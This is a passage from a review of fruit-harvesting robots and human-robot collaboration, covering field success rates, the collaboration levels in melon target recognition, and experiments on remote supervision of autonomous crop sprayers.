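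Averages across projects don't show such choices. Williams and colleagues compared their robot with a 2014 review by Bac and colleagues of about 50 harvesting projects from three decades. On average, those robots located 85% of the fruit, detached 75% of what they located, harvested 66% overall and damaged 5%, taking 33 seconds per fruit. By that standard, SWEEPER was below average even in the pruned crop. However, only 11 of the projects reported a harvest success rate, and teams with poor results had less reason to report one. SWEEPER's 18% in an ordinary crop is probably a better guide to what a pepper grower would have got at the time.

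### Recent results

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of the recent trials, which tested a two-armed robot in two commercial orchards in Washington State in October 2025. Each arm is a hollow tube with a soft suction cup at the end, which holds the apple while the arm twists it off. The robot succeeded in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts, and each arm took 7.53 seconds per attempt. With both arms working, that comes to about one picked apple every 4.7 seconds, excluding the time to move between trees.

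The 80% covers only apples that the software had found and the arms could reach. It also excludes stops where the team was still calibrating the machine. On a separate set of orchard photographs, the software found 81% of the apples. If it did as well in Washington, one attempt at each apple it found would have picked about 65% of the apples visible to the camera. However, the robot takes new pictures as it works and would find some of the others later.

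Damage to the apples was moderate. Of 297 robot-picked apples in Michigan, 91% kept the top US grade, compared with 98% of hand-picked apples sent through the same conveyors. After a month in cold storage, 2.4% to 4.9% of the robot-picked apples in Washington had bruises, compared with 1.3% of those picked and handled entirely by hand. Punctures affected 12% to 19% of the robot-picked apples and 6.5% of the hand-picked ones, and about a third of the robot-picked apples had lost their stems, though the paper describes the damage as limited.

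The other recent trials are much smaller. *Force Sensor-Based Picking Pattern Analysis and Two-Jaw Gripper Design* (2026) reports that a cherry tomato robot succeeded in 85% of 50 greenhouse trials, damaged 2% of the fruit and took about 8.4 seconds per tomato. The success rate must be approximate, since 85% of 50 is 42.5.

*CLASP* (2026) describes a robot that picks blueberries a cluster at a time. On a research farm in Georgia, it succeeded with 23 of 25 clusters. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 75% to 98%. When people lined the gripper up by hand, it picked at 58% of a human picker's speed. The developers concluded that finding and approaching the clusters limited the robot more than the gripper did, the opposite of what happened with the lettuces.

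In *Learning to Pick* (2025), a robot that had learned from human demonstrations picked partly hidden strawberries better than a conventionally programmed one, but only in a laboratory. The low-cost arm in *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* (2026) learned from demonstrations of the whole job, from reaching for the stalk to twisting and pulling the fruit off. Its developers wanted to avoid the errors that build up when one program finds the stalk and another plans the movement. The greenhouse system in *Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims at the centre of the fruit without modelling the stalk, and it cannot move its camera to look around leaves.

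| Crop | Condition of the crop | Share picked | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet pepper, 2020 | Ordinary greenhouse crop | 18% | All ripe fruit |
| Sweet pepper, 2020 | Pruned greenhouse crop | 49% | All ripe fruit |
| Kiwifruit, 2017 | Pergola orchards | 51% | All fruit |
| Kiwifruit, 2019 | Pergola orchards | 56% | All fruit |
| Apple, 2026 | Trees trained as flat walls or slim spindles | 80% | Attempts |
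| Lettuce, 2026 | Hydroponic greenhouse | 75% | Attempts |
| Cherry tomato, 2026 | Greenhouse | 85% | Attempts |
| Blueberry, 2026 | Research farm | 92% | Attempts on clusters |

Reported success rates have been much higher since 2020, partly because developers of the newer robots divided the number of fruit picked by the number of attempts, while the older pepper and kiwifruit teams divided it by all the fruit. The kiwifruit robot's rate rose by 30 percentage points when its developers counted only the fruit within reach.

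### Have learned systems narrowed the gap?

SWEEPER followed steps that programmers had written. Many newer robots learn their movements in simulation or from recordings of people doing the job. If learning helps robots cope with changed conditions, their performance should drop less when they move from a prepared crop to an ordinary one.

A pepper-picking robot from 2024 uses a neural network to turn images from its gripper's camera into movements. Its developers trained the network on 300 demonstrations of a person cutting peppers with handheld shears. In a field in Iowa, the robot cut and held 64 peppers in 221 attempts, or 29%, at 31.7 seconds each. It succeeded with 43% of the easy peppers, which had upright stalks and little leaf cover, and with 18% of the rest.

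The paper treats its easy peppers as equivalent to a pruned crop. On that basis, the learned robot did slightly worse than SWEEPER in good conditions and the same in ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because sun and an unprotected field made the learned robot's job harder, while a person made it easier by steering the gripper with a joystick until the target pepper was in view. SWEEPER had to find its own peppers.

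The robot with the trained network failed most often by missing the stalk. The developers suspected that the network was steering by the large, colourful pepper instead of the thin stalk it had to cut. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) attributes the failures to the network's reliance on irrelevant parts of the image. It proposes altering the relevant and irrelevant parts of the training pictures in different ways, so that the network learns which parts matter.

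A conventional two-armed robot had similar trouble in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026). It harvested 92% of peppers in simulation but only 30 of 47 real ones, which hung from artificial plants indoors. In 13 of the 17 failures, the cutter missed the stalk by a small vertical distance. The developers blamed these misses partly on the strings that held the peppers up.

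The gap may be smaller for apples. Zhu and colleagues report that their group's earlier one-armed robot picked between 65% and 82% of its targets, depending on how complex the canopy was. The new robot's results were about the same in both Washington orchards, but growers had trained the trees there into narrow shapes, so the robot did not have to pick from a wide, dense canopy.

Leaves remain the main difficulty, even with a large pretrained vision model. When an apple was in plain view, the software's estimate of its position was off by about 1 mm on average. When something partly hid the apple, the average error was 9 mm, and one estimate in 20 was off by more than 27 mm. The suction cup can attach when it is up to 15 mm off centre, so the larger errors can make the robot miss the apple.

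There is little sign so far that learning has narrowed the performance gap between prepared and ordinary crops. A convincing test would be to run the same robot in pruned and unpruned plots of one variety and count all the ripe fruit, as the SWEEPER team did.

### The work people do around the robot

Somebody has to bring these robots to the fruit. In the Washington trials, a tractor pulled the apple robot to each stop, and an operator then lined the platform up with the tree. The robot made about nine picking attempts per stop, which would take its two arms little more than half a minute. It therefore needed a person about as often as the least reliable maize robots did, but for a planned adjustment rather than to recover from a failure. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) describes trials of the apple robot's predecessor, in which the operator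 also had to end the picking cycle at each stop. People drove the blueberry robot between bushes by remote control. SWEEPER needed less help with moving because it could advance along a row by itself once someone had brought it there.

People also deal with faults. If a joint on the apple robot stops reporting its position for half a second, the robot makes an emergency stop, and someone has to move the arms to a safe position by hand before it can restart. Other faults go unnoticed. The 2024 pepper robot's software was wrong 29% of the time when it registered a pepper in the gripper, and once mistook a leaf for a pepper. The apple robot checks its grip more simply, with pressure sensors that show whether an apple is blocking the suction.

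The SWEEPER team envisaged the robot going through the crop first, with people picking the rest afterwards. Whether that saves labour depends on how much time someone has to spend supervising the robot. SWEEPER takes 24 seconds to pick a pepper, which saves a person about six seconds of picking. If someone has to supervise it for more than 25% of its working time, supervision takes more labour than the robot saves. At the laboratory speed of 15 seconds per pepper, the limit would be 40%.

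In a pruned crop with 1,000 ripe peppers, SWEEPER would pick about 490, saving about 49 minutes of hand picking at six seconds per pepper. The extra pruning and the supervision together would have to take less time than that for the robot to save labour. The 49-minute estimate is optimistic because the peppers left over are the hidden ones, which probably take a person longer than six seconds each.

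WUR's safety rules for its prototype required everyone to stay two metres away from the robot, which kept other workers out of the rows on both sides. The follow-up crew would have to work in another part of the greenhouse or come back later.

A person could instead help remotely by marking fruit on a camera image, which researchers have tested in experiments on shared target recognition. Marking helps the robot detect fruit and judge ripeness, but doesn't improve its reach or grip. If the apple robot found 99% of visible apples instead of 81%, the share it picked in one attempt would rise from about 65% to at most 79%, because the apples a person added would tend to be partly hidden ones, which the arm often misses.

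*Enhanced View Planning for Robotic Harvesting* (2025) proposes that a robot ask a person for help only when it fails, and learn from the correction. The paper's robot had learned from people how to move a camera to see past leaves, and it found a good view 87% of the time in simulation and 67% in real tests. Asking only after failures would take less of a person's time than marking every fruit, provided the robot can detect its failures.

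### Robots that carry trays

Another way to divide the work is for people to do all the picking and robots to do the carrying. After filling a tray, a strawberry picker normally has to walk to an unloading station, queue to hand it in, collect an empty one and walk back. *Predictive Scheduling of Collaborative Mobile Robots for Improved Crop-transport Logistics* (2021) studies robots that take over this transport. It measures harvesting efficiency as the time spent filling a tray, including any move to a new furrow, divided by the total time for that tray, averaged over all trays.

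The possible gain depends on how far people have to walk. Suppose a picker takes eight minutes to fill a tray and two minutes to deliver it and return. The efficiency is 80%, and the picker fills six trays an hour. If a robot cuts the two minutes to 30 seconds, efficiency rises to 94% and the picker fills about seven trays an hour, 18% more. Eliminating the two minutes entirely would add 25%, and this limit would be lower in a field with short rows.

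If a robot arrives late, the picker has to wait with a full tray. The paper's scheduling method therefore tries to send the robot before the tray is full, and also tracks how long pickers wait. The robot has to drive between the rows without getting stuck, but it doesn't have to find ripe strawberries behind leaves or cut stalks. If it breaks down, the picker can carry the tray to the station as before, and no fruit is lost.

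## Experiments on sharing recognition between person and machine

A person can spot a melon in a photograph without being in the field, so finding the fruit is one of the easier parts of a picking robot's job to share. The Israeli engineers Avital Bechar and Yael Edan began testing ways to share this task around 2000, using pictures of melon fields. They and their colleagues then spent more than a decade working out when a person's help is worth the time it takes.

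### Four collaboration levels

In *Human‐robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots*, Bechar and Edan (2003) wanted to improve software that missed many melons and raised many false alarms. They varied the collaboration level, or how much the system does by itself and how the person takes part. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (Benos, Moysiadis and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels that most later studies of this kind also compared. The last column of the table follows from the definitions of these levels.

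| Level | What the robot does | What the person does | A mark nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Nothing | Finds and marks every target | Does not arise |
| Robot suggests | Proposes targets | Confirms the correct ones and adds any it missed | Lapses |
| Robot marks | Marks targets | Cancels the wrong marks and adds any it missed | Stands |
| Robot alone | Marks targets | Nothing | Stands |

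The review matches these levels to a ten-point scale from Parasuraman and colleagues, on which 1 means the person does everything and 10 means the machine decides and acts alone. Suggesting corresponds to points 3 and 4, where the person can still choose something else. Marking corresponds to points 5 to 7. At point 6, for example, the machine carries out its decision unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

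The two middle levels can look almost the same on a screen, but their results differ a great deal when the person is busy. Suppose a picture set contains 100 melons, and the software correctly marks 75 of them and wrongly marks 40 leaves and stones. The person is interrupted after checking half of the marks. If the robot was suggesting, it ignores the unchecked marks and picks about 37 melons. If it was marking, it acts on the unchecked marks too, so it goes after nearly all 75 melons and about 20 leaves and stones. A melon grower would probably prefer the wasted movements to the lost fruit. If the robot were cutting out weeds and the wrong marks were on crop plants, the grower would want the robot to ignore unchecked marks.

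The levels also require different amounts of clicking. When the robot suggests marks, the person has to confirm every correct one, and when the robot makes the marks itself, the person has to correct every wrong one. Correcting therefore takes fewer actions when more than half of the marks are correct, as they usually will be on easy pictures. In harsh shadow or dense leaves, the software may produce more wrong marks than correct ones, and then confirming is quicker.

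### The melon experiments

Bechar and Edan compared the four levels on field images. People and software working together found more melons than either did alone, and detection took less time. Benos and colleagues put the improvement at 4% over a person alone and 14% over the software alone. An earlier conference paper on the same four levels, *Human-Machine Collaboration for Melons Detection* (2000), reports that including a person reduced detection time by 20%, the number of operations by 40% and "net operations" by 67%. *REDECA*, a 2021 review of artificial intelligence in occupational safety, also gives the 20% reduction and says the collaboration recognised an average of 94% to 100% of the melons.

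If the improvements are in percentage points and the team found 94% of the melons, a person alone found about 90% and the software about 80%. If the person and the software missed melons independently, together they would miss only 2%. The team missed up to 6%, so they probably tended to overlook the same melons, as one would expect if leaves covered them.

The percentage reduction in time was half the percentage reduction in operations, which suggests that people spent much of their time searching the pictures. If each operation took equally long and search time did not change, operations took up half the original time. Software that eliminated every operation but still left the person to search each picture would then save at most 50% of the original time.

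Researchers would need about 700 melons at each level to reliably detect a four-point gain over a person alone, from a hit rate of 90% to 94%, or somewhat fewer if everyone searched the same pictures. Benos and colleagues rated the study's methods highly overall but marked it down for how well its participants represented the people who would do the work. They note that participants in this field of research are often a few university students or the researchers themselves.

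The melon results have also had more influence than one experiment normally would. Five of the six melon studies in the review are simulations, and at least one of those took its human performance figures from the melon experiment. The review's finding that collaboration improved detection in every case is therefore supported by much less independent evidence than readers might assume from the number of papers.

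### Combining two hit rates

A hit rate is the share of real targets that a searcher finds. When the robot suggests and the person confirms, the team's hit rate is

p = r·a + (1 − r)·b

where r is the robot's hit rate, a is the rate at which the person confirms the robot's hits, and b is the rate at which the person finds the targets the robot missed.

If a robot finds 75 of 100 melons, a person who confirms 97% of these keeps about 73. If the person also finds 70% of the other 25, the team's hit rate is 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.90. The team still misses about ten melons, including two that the robot found but the person wrongly rejected.

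Whether the software helped depends on what the person would have found alone. Suppose that without the marks the person would have found 91% of the 75 melons the software detects and 70% of the rest, or 86 in all. In that case, the software adds four melons by drawing the person's attention to fruit they would have overlooked.

Marks can also make people search less carefully, because a picture covered in them looks finished. Suppose the same person would have found 88% of the 25 difficult melons on an unmarked picture but finds only 70% on a marked one. The person alone would have found 90 melons, as many as the team, so the software would have added nothing to the total. An experiment that reports only the team's total cannot show this effect, because the gains among the other melons offset the losses among the difficult ones.

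False alarms combine in the same way. Suppose the pictures also contain 400 leaves and stones that could be mistaken for melons, and the software wrongly marks 10% of them. If the person accepts 5% of these wrong marks and wrongly adds 1% of the remaining objects, the team raises about six false alarms, compared with 40 for the software alone. In this example the person helps much more by removing false alarms than by finding extra fruit.

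### What mistakes and time cost

More hits do not make a level better if they cost too much. Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009), in *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human-Robot Collaboration in Target Recognition*, combined the benefits and costs in one value function. It adds up the gains from hits and from correct rejections, which means leaving non-targets alone, and subtracts the costs of misses, false alarms, operations and time. Leaving out the separate charge for operations, it looks like this:

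V = N × [P × (h·G − (1 − h)·M) + (1 − P) × ((1 − f)·R − f·F)] − T·w

N is the number of objects in the pictures and P is the share of them that are targets. The hit rate is h and the false alarm rate is f. G is the gain from a hit, M the cost of a miss, R the gain from a correct rejection and F the cost of a false alarm. T is the person's time and w is the price of that time.

The table applies this to the 100 melons and 400 other objects. It assumes that a miss costs only the lost fruit, a correct rejection earns nothing, and labour costs $18 an hour. The times are also assumed, guided by the 20% saving in the melon experiments. When the robot marks, the person wrongly cancels 1% of its hits and overlooks a fifth of its false marks.

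| Level | Melons found | False alarms | Person's time | Value if fruit earns 20¢ and a false alarm costs 5¢ | Value if fruit earns 20¢ and a false alarm costs 30¢ | Value if fruit earns 2¢ and a false alarm costs 0.5¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 86 | 4 | 300 s | $15.50 | $14.50 | $0.20 |
| Robot suggests | 90 | 6 | 240 s | $16.50 | **$15.00** | $0.57 |
| Robot marks | 92 | 12 | 200 s | **$16.80** | $13.80 | $0.78 |
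| Robot alone | 75 | 40 | 0 s | $13.00 | $3.00 | **$1.30** |

The searchers perform identically in all three value columns, but a different level is best in each. When false alarms are cheap, the robot should mark and the person correct, because this finds the most fruit in the least time. When a false alarm costs 30¢, perhaps because the arm damages the plant, the six extra false alarms cost more than the two extra melons earn, so the person should confirm each mark instead. When the fruit is worth only 2¢, 200 seconds of a person's time costs $1.00 and improves the result by only 48¢. The person would have to finish within 96 seconds for the improvement to cover the cost of their time.

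Benos and colleagues summarise a later simulation of operating costs, which similarly found that people's decision time strongly affects the system's performance. The choice of level therefore depends partly on the screen layout and connection speed, because a two-second wait for a picture to load uses up paid time just as hesitation does.

If each false alarm cost a dollar, the person in this example would do better working alone. In the cases Bechar and colleagues tested in 2009, working alone was never the best level. The two results are compatible because the 2009 study adjusted how readily the person and the robot mark an object to find each level's best possible performance, while the table keeps these settings fixed. A robot that raises expensive false alarms can be set to mark only objects it detects with near certainty. At the extreme, it marks almost nothing and the person works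 almost unaided, so the team should rarely do much worse than the person alone.

The value function also determines the threshold for marking an object. A person should mark an object if the probability that it is a target exceeds (R + F) ÷ (R + F + G + M). In the table's first value column this is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%, so the person should mark even quite doubtful objects. In the next column it is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. If an employer switches the robot from picking fruit to cutting out plants, the person therefore has to become stricter, even if the pictures look the same.

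### When the robot should work alone

The 2009 analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a searcher can tell targets from other objects from how willing the searcher is to mark them. The ability to tell them apart is called sensitivity, and a standard measure of it is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A lower threshold raises both rates and leaves d′ roughly unchanged, while a clearer picture raises d′.

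In the example, sensitivity, the ability to tell melons from leaves, is about 2.0 for the software and about 3.4 for the person alone. The team reaches 3.5 when the robot suggests melons and 3.3, slightly worse than the person alone, when it marks them. The team still finds the most melons when the robot marks them because it lets more doubtful marks through, which is worthwhile only when false alarms do little harm.

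Bechar and colleagues found that the robot should work alone when its sensitivity is higher than the person's. At both middle levels the person has the last word, so the weaker judge can overrule the better one, and the grower pays for the time this takes. Even a weaker searcher can notice things that a better one overlooks, so a system that weighted each opinion by its past accuracy could still benefit from the weaker one, provided it cost little to obtain.

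In an earlier version of the analysis, *Optimal collaboration in human-robot target recognition systems*, Bechar, Edan and Meyer (2006) concluded that collaboration always improves on the best a single person can do. By 2009 the group had softened this to "in general". The softer wording is safer because the calculation assumes that people adjust their thresholds to suit the costs, which a tired worker clicking through hundreds of pictures may not do.

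Picture difficulty matters because it usually affects the person and the software unequally. Glare may sharply reduce the software's sensitivity while the person can still make out the fruit, in which case more human involvement helps. The software may do better on thousands of clear, nearly identical pictures because a person's attention can wander, a weakness that Fitts's group had already noted in people who monitor machines. One field can contain both kinds of picture, so the best level of human involvement may change between morning and noon.

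### Changing level during the work

Tkach, Bechar and Edan (2011), in *Switching between collaboration levels in a human-robot target recognition system*, developed algorithms that change the collaboration level during the task. The algorithms run in a closed-loop controller, which makes adjustments based on the system's performance so far. If the light worsens, the person gets tired or the software starts to make more errors, the controller can switch the team to a level that suits the new conditions.

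The group tested the algorithms in simulation, with 200 runs for each of several distributions of target probability and with human performance figures from the melon experiment. In some cases switching improved the system's performance by more than 90%. Such a percentage is hard to interpret without the starting value, because a small gain over a low starting value can produce a large percentage. In the table above, moving from a person alone to the robot marking raises the value by 8% when melons earn 20¢. The same move nearly quadruples it when they earn 2¢, because the person alone earned almost nothing.

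In a simulation the modeller knows where every melon is, but in the field a controller has to estimate the software's error rates from the person's corrections. This works reasonably well at either middle level, because the marks that the person cancels or adds reveal some of the software's mistakes. Once the controller lets the robot work alone, the corrections stop, so the controller has no evidence that it should bring the person back if the software begins to miss fruit. It would need occasional spot checks to avoid getting stuck at the autonomous level.

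Switching also makes the task harder for the person. Someone used to cancelling wrong marks who must suddenly confirm correct ones has to reverse a habit, and will probably make mistakes at first. If the controller switches often to follow small changes in the light, those mistakes could eliminate the gain. A controller that waits until another level looks clearly better would switch less often and lose little, since it would only pass up levels with nearly equal values.

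### A sprayer with a remote helper

The same approach can guide a sprayer, where a target is an area of the plant that needs treatment. In *Human-robot cooperative precision spraying*, Berenstein and Edan defined four collaboration levels for marking the areas to spray and a function that estimates the profit from spraying in dollars. In 2017 they followed this with a working machine, described in *Human-robot collaborative site-specific sprayer*. A remote person helped the robot find and spray its targets, and spray use fell by 50%. Benos and colleagues list this as a field experiment on grapes, which makes it stronger evidence about farm work than the melon pictures.

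The saving is substantial because growers spray grapes so often. But a sprayer can also save material by missing its targets. If grape clusters fill 30% of the area within the sprayer's reach, a machine that treats 90% of the cluster area and a third of everything else uses half the usual spray. One that treats only 60% of the cluster area and 46% of the rest uses the same amount but leaves four times as much fruit unprotected. Feasibility in the sprayer experiment was therefore judged by the rates of true and false positives as well as by the amount of spray.

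When spraying against disease, a miss usually costs far more than a false alarm. If an untreated cluster costs 20 times as much as a needless squirt, then under the threshold formula the person should mark any area with more than about a 5% chance of containing a cluster. Someone following this rule would deliberately spray many leaves and would probably save less spray than a helper who marked only obvious clusters, but the grower would be better off.

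### Which mistakes people prefer to correct

In *Toward Robot Co-Labourers for Intelligent Farming*, Huang (2020) had 30 people work with two neural networks that find strawberries in pictures. Each person used both networks in random order, under the neutral names Robot F and Robot Y. Robot F marked more things that were not strawberries, while Robot Y missed more strawberries.

| Average per session | Robot F | Robot Y |
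|---|---|---|
| Strawberries found | 52.7 | 36.5 |
| False marks | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Strawberries missed | 29.0 | 43.0 |
| Share of strawberries found | 65% | 46% |
| Interaction time | 472 s | 456 s |

Of the 30 people, 29 mentioned the difference between the two robots without difficulty, and they were more tolerant of false marks than of missed strawberries. Benos and colleagues summarise a strawberry experiment, probably the same one, in which experienced and inexperienced people shared this preference. The preference makes practical sense, because a false mark is already on the screen and takes one action to remove, while a missed strawberry has to be found first.

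However, people may have preferred Robot F because it made fewer mistakes overall. It found 16 more strawberries per session and made only six more false marks. To isolate the effect of the type of mistake, the two robots would have to make the same total number of mistakes. The experiment also does not show which kind of network is better, because the developers trained Robot F on 540 pictures and Robot Y on only 145.

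Neither network was more accurate than a person working alone. The users still felt that a robot would speed up the job, but the recorded times cast some doubt on this. With either robot, people spent just under six seconds per strawberry, which is about as long as a greenhouse worker takes to pick a pepper, according to the Wageningen magazine article on SWEEPER. At that speed, checking the fruit takes about as much labour as picking it, though people would no doubt get faster with practice and a better screen.

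The preference for false marks suggests that software can mark more freely when a person checks its marks, because the person removes most of the false ones. Without that check, every false mark makes the arm reach for a leaf, so the software should be fairly strict. Developers who choose a threshold by testing the software on its own may therefore choose one that is too strict for use with a person.

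### Sharing recognition with better software

Image recognition has improved greatly since the melon experiments, but hit rates in the field have risen less because developers have moved on to harder scenes. The apple-picking robot that Zhu and colleagues tested found 81% of the apples in a set of orchard photographs, about the same share as the melon software seems to have found more than 20 years earlier. Apples among leaves and branches are probably much harder to find than melons on the ground. A person can still improve the hit rate of such a system, and the joint hit rate formula shows how long this will remain true.

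The table still assumes that the person confirms 97% of correct marks. The middle column uses the earlier assumption that the person finds 70% of the fruit the software missed. The last column lowers this to 40%, because the fruit that good software misses will tend to be hard for people to see too.

| Software's hit rate | Team's hit rate if the person finds 70% of the misses | Team's hit rate if the person finds 40% of the misses |
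|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 83% |
| 81% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 94% | 91% |
| 95% | 96% | 94% |
| 98% | 96% | 96% |

The person stops adding hits once the software's hit rate passes b ÷ (b + 1 − a), which is 96% in the middle column and 93% in the last. Above that rate, the person wrongly rejects more fruit than they find. The apple software's rate of 81% is well below this limit, so the finding that a team detects more than software alone still holds for it. With software that finds 98% of its targets, people should stop confirming every mark, though they may still be useful for removing false alarms where these are expensive.

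At the 81% hit rate, a person who finds 70% of the apples the robot misses would add at most nine picked apples per 100, because the robot's arms fail to pick some of the apples found. Checking 100 apples at six seconds each takes ten minutes, in which a worker who picks one every six seconds could pick 100. To save labour, the checker would have to get through all 100 in less than a minute, which is about how long that worker needs to pick nine. A checker who needed six seconds per apple would also fall behind the robot, whose two arms make an attempt about every four seconds.

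One way to reduce the checking is to send the person only the marks the software is unsure about. This suits ambiguous cases, such as a shadow that might be a fruit. However, the person never sees the software's confident mistakes, such as consistently taking a crop seedling for a weed, and these do the most damage if left uncorrected.

Spot checks are better at catching mistakes that the software makes with high confidence, and they take little time. Suppose a weeding robot normally misjudges 2% of plants, and a change in the light or the crop raises this to 10%. Once an hour, a person looks at 50 randomly chosen plants and stops the robot if the software has misjudged three or more. Each check would have an 89% chance of catching the rise to 10%, and about a 1 in 13 chance of stopping a robot that is working normally. At six seconds per plant, the checks would take five minutes an hour,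 a supervision share of about 8%. A person who tried to check every plant would spend the whole day doing it and still not get through most of a large field.

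## Experiments with people who supervise farm machines from a distance

Someone supervising a moving sprayer through a screen has to notice a problem, understand it, and act before it does much damage, all while the machine keeps working. Most experiments on this kind of supervision come from Daniel Mann's research group at the University of Manitoba in Canada, which has people watch simulated crop sprayers. The group has learned a good deal about displays and warnings, but none of its experiments kept people watching for anything close to a full working day.

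### What a supervisor needs to see

Researchers usually divide situation awareness into three levels proposed by the American engineer Mica Endsley: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Someone supervising a sprayer might see that the flow rate has dropped, understand that a nozzle is blocked, and predict that a strip of the crop will go unsprayed.

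A driver in the cab gets much of this information by looking around, listening and feeling the machine vibrate. Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, observed one sprayer operator and identified nine areas that he looked at. He spent 39% of his time looking ahead, though with only one operator the percentage is a rough guide at best.

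The group also asked 29 people with at least two years' experience operating a sprayer to judge ten video clips, filmed from different positions around a machine at work. Mann, Edet and colleagues report in *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines* that the operators preferred views of the boom (the long arm that carries the nozzles), the field ahead, and the sprayer from the air. These views let them judge the spray pattern, drift, boom height, obstacles, wet spots and the state of the crop. Five of the ten clips contained little information relevant to spraying.

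In a survey of the farming community, at least three quarters of respondents wanted the supervisor's screen to show boom height, nozzle status, application rate, travel speed and wind. They also wanted warnings about blocked nozzles, obstacles, lost satellite signals and unexpected shutdowns. Most wanted live video as well.

However, giving people what they ask for may not help them notice more. Folorunsho (2021) compared nine combinations of camera height and tilt in *The influence of camera placement on the situation awareness*. People preferred a camera 1.5 m above the ground and tilted 30° downwards, but the tilt did not significantly affect how hard they found it to spot and interpret frisbees scattered on the soil.

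### Does live video help?

Panfilov (2017), in *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, tested whether video helps people catch faults. Seventeen people, five of them with farming experience, watched a simulated sprayer on two screens. The right screen showed dials and icons, and the left showed recordings from four cameras on a real sprayer. Each person completed 24 trials, half without the video, and used a paper form to mark every fault they noticed. Each trial lasted about two minutes and contained five or six faults.

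People caught 93% of the faults without video and 84% with it. Even on the large dials, the rate fell from 98% to 91% when the video was on. Panfilov attributes the drop to the second screen dividing people's attention without helping them much.

Farmers most need a human check when a sensor fails silently. Video should also be most valuable then, because the dials look normal and only the picture shows the fault. Panfilov included some faults of this kind, and people watching live video caught just 15% of them. They noticed about a third of the blocked nozzles and a quarter of the wrong speeds, but only 3% of the wrong boom heights, and they never noticed that the sprayer had left its path. The 84% average seems to leave these faults out.

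People caught far more blocked nozzles with a well-designed icon than with video alone. When a sensor registered a blockage, a green circle on the right-hand screen turned into a red square. People caught 96% of blockages with the icon and video together and 97% with the icon alone, compared with 35% with video alone. They didn't have to watch the icon's corner of the screen closely.

By the end of the experiment, participants were spending about 70% of their time looking at the dials and icons. All 17 still said a supervisor should have the video, though 14 wanted it only on demand.

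By contrast, Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, found that people identified faults more accurately when they could see video of the machine's booms. Twenty people with no farming experience each completed two ten-minute trials with eight faults in each. Both displays had indicators and a forward camera view, and one also had two screens showing the left and right booms. Participants clicked when they noticed a fault and then chose it from a list. They chose correctly 150 times out of 160 (94%) with the boom video and 126 times out of 160 (79%) without it.

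Response times hardly differed, at 3.0 seconds with the boom video and 2.9 without. People rated the version with video easier to use, giving it 80 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey, against 64 for the version without it. A score of 68 counts as above average. Nunoo's statistical test of accuracy treated all the answers as independent, although each person gave eight with each display, so the difference in accuracy is somewhat less certain than the test result indicates.

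The pace of the faults probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. Panfilov's participants faced a new fault about every 22 seconds, so looking at the video could make them miss a dial. Nunoo's participants had 75 seconds between faults, which gave them time to notice a red indicator and then check the picture. The tasks also differed, since Panfilov scored people on noticing faults and Nunoo scored them on identifying faults correctly.

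The results of both studies suggest that video is a good way to find out what an alert means but a poor way to discover a fault. Most participants wanted to use it in roughly this way, with 14 of 17 in Panfilov's study and 15 of 20 in Nunoo's preferring video on demand.

### Getting the supervisor's attention

Video on demand is useful only if something prompts the supervisor to look, and the best kind of prompt may depend on where the supervisor is. Mann and Uduak Edet distinguish four places a supervisor could be: in another machine in the same field, at the edge of the field, in the farm office, or somewhere off the farm. Mann and colleagues report that the edge of the field was the most practical choice for large grain farms. A supervisor there can reach a stuck machine quickly and can refill tanks or make repairs, but may not be looking at a screen.

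Edet and Mann compared seven kinds of warning: a visual signal, a sound, a vibration, the three possible pairs, and all three together. People played a computer game while a simulated sprayer ran on another screen, and pressed a button when they noticed a warning. They responded fastest to the visual signal with vibration in a quiet room, with office noise and with tractor noise, but the difference was statistically significant only with tractor noise. Edet therefore recommends this pair for supervisors working within earshot of a tractor in the thesis *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*.

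A later experiment found the reverse, with vibration having a significant advantage over sound in quiet conditions but not with tractor noise. In *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines* (Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann, 2025), 25 people sat in a tractor cab and searched the internet for answers to farming questions while a simulated sprayer ran on a lower screen. Each warning combined a visual signal with either a sound or a vibrating wristband.

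The disagreement matters little in practice because the differences in response time are tiny. Ezeagba (2025), in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, reports average response times of about 2.46 seconds with vibration and 2.49 with sound. A tractor at 8 km/h moves about 8 cm in the extra time. In another experiment in the thesis, people without farming experience responded faster to the pair with sound. Designers can reasonably choose between vibration and sound on other grounds, such as comfort. In the tractor cab, 76% of people preferred vibration, mostly because they found it hard to distinguish the warning sound from the background noise.

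A warning also has to convey what is wrong. When Ezeagba tested one type of signal at a time, people understood visual warnings best and judged their urgency most accurately, and 84% preferred them, while vibration came last. A buzz on the wrist can get a supervisor's attention, but it can't easily indicate whether a nozzle has blocked or the tractor has encountered a cow.

Spoken alerts can do both jobs while the supervisor keeps looking at other work. *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots* (Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) describes an experiment in which 13 people from a university supervised five simulated robots while solving word-search puzzles. Each run lasted about eight minutes and contained 15 failures: five collisions with the crop row, five obstacles and five blockages that needed a person in the field. Participants named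 the robot to fix, learned what had gone wrong and spoke the right command.

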